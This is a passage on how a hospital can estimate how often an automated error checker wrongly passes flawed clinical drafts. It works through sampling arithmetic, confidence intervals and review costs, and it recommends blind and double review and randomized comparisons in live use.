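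Suppose a checker flags 1,000 of 10,000 drafts, and clinicians confirm an error in 400 of them. Independent reviewers then read 300 randomly chosen drafts from the 9,000 that passed and find errors in 6, or 2%. This suggests that about 180 of the passed drafts contain an error. The estimated false acceptance rate is

180 / (180 + 400) = 31%.

Six errors are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the 2% runs from 0.9% to 4.3%, which puts the false acceptance rate between about 17% and 49%. Reviewing 1,200 passed drafts and finding 24 errors would narrow the range to between 23% and 40%. At ten minutes and $50 per review, the figures Croxford and colleagues used, the smaller sample would take 50 hours and cost $15,000, and the larger one would take 200 hours and cost $60,000. A hospital could get a more precise estimate from the same number of reviews by sampling more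 heavily from drafts where errors are likely, such as those for patients with long medication lists, and weighting the results accordingly.

The reviewers should work from the patient's record without seeing the checker's verdict, because knowing that a draft passed might make them less attentive too. At least some drafts need two reviewers, since clinicians often disagree about whether a claim is unsupported. The hospital should also count errors by type. In the emergency department, a single catch rate of 55% would not have shown that doctors found most of the unsupported additions but few of the wrong expansions.

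A silent mode like Penda's would also let a hospital measure false reassurance in live care. The hospital could run the checker on every draft, show clinicians the verdict on a random half, and compare the two halves by how often clinicians corrected errors that the checker had missed.
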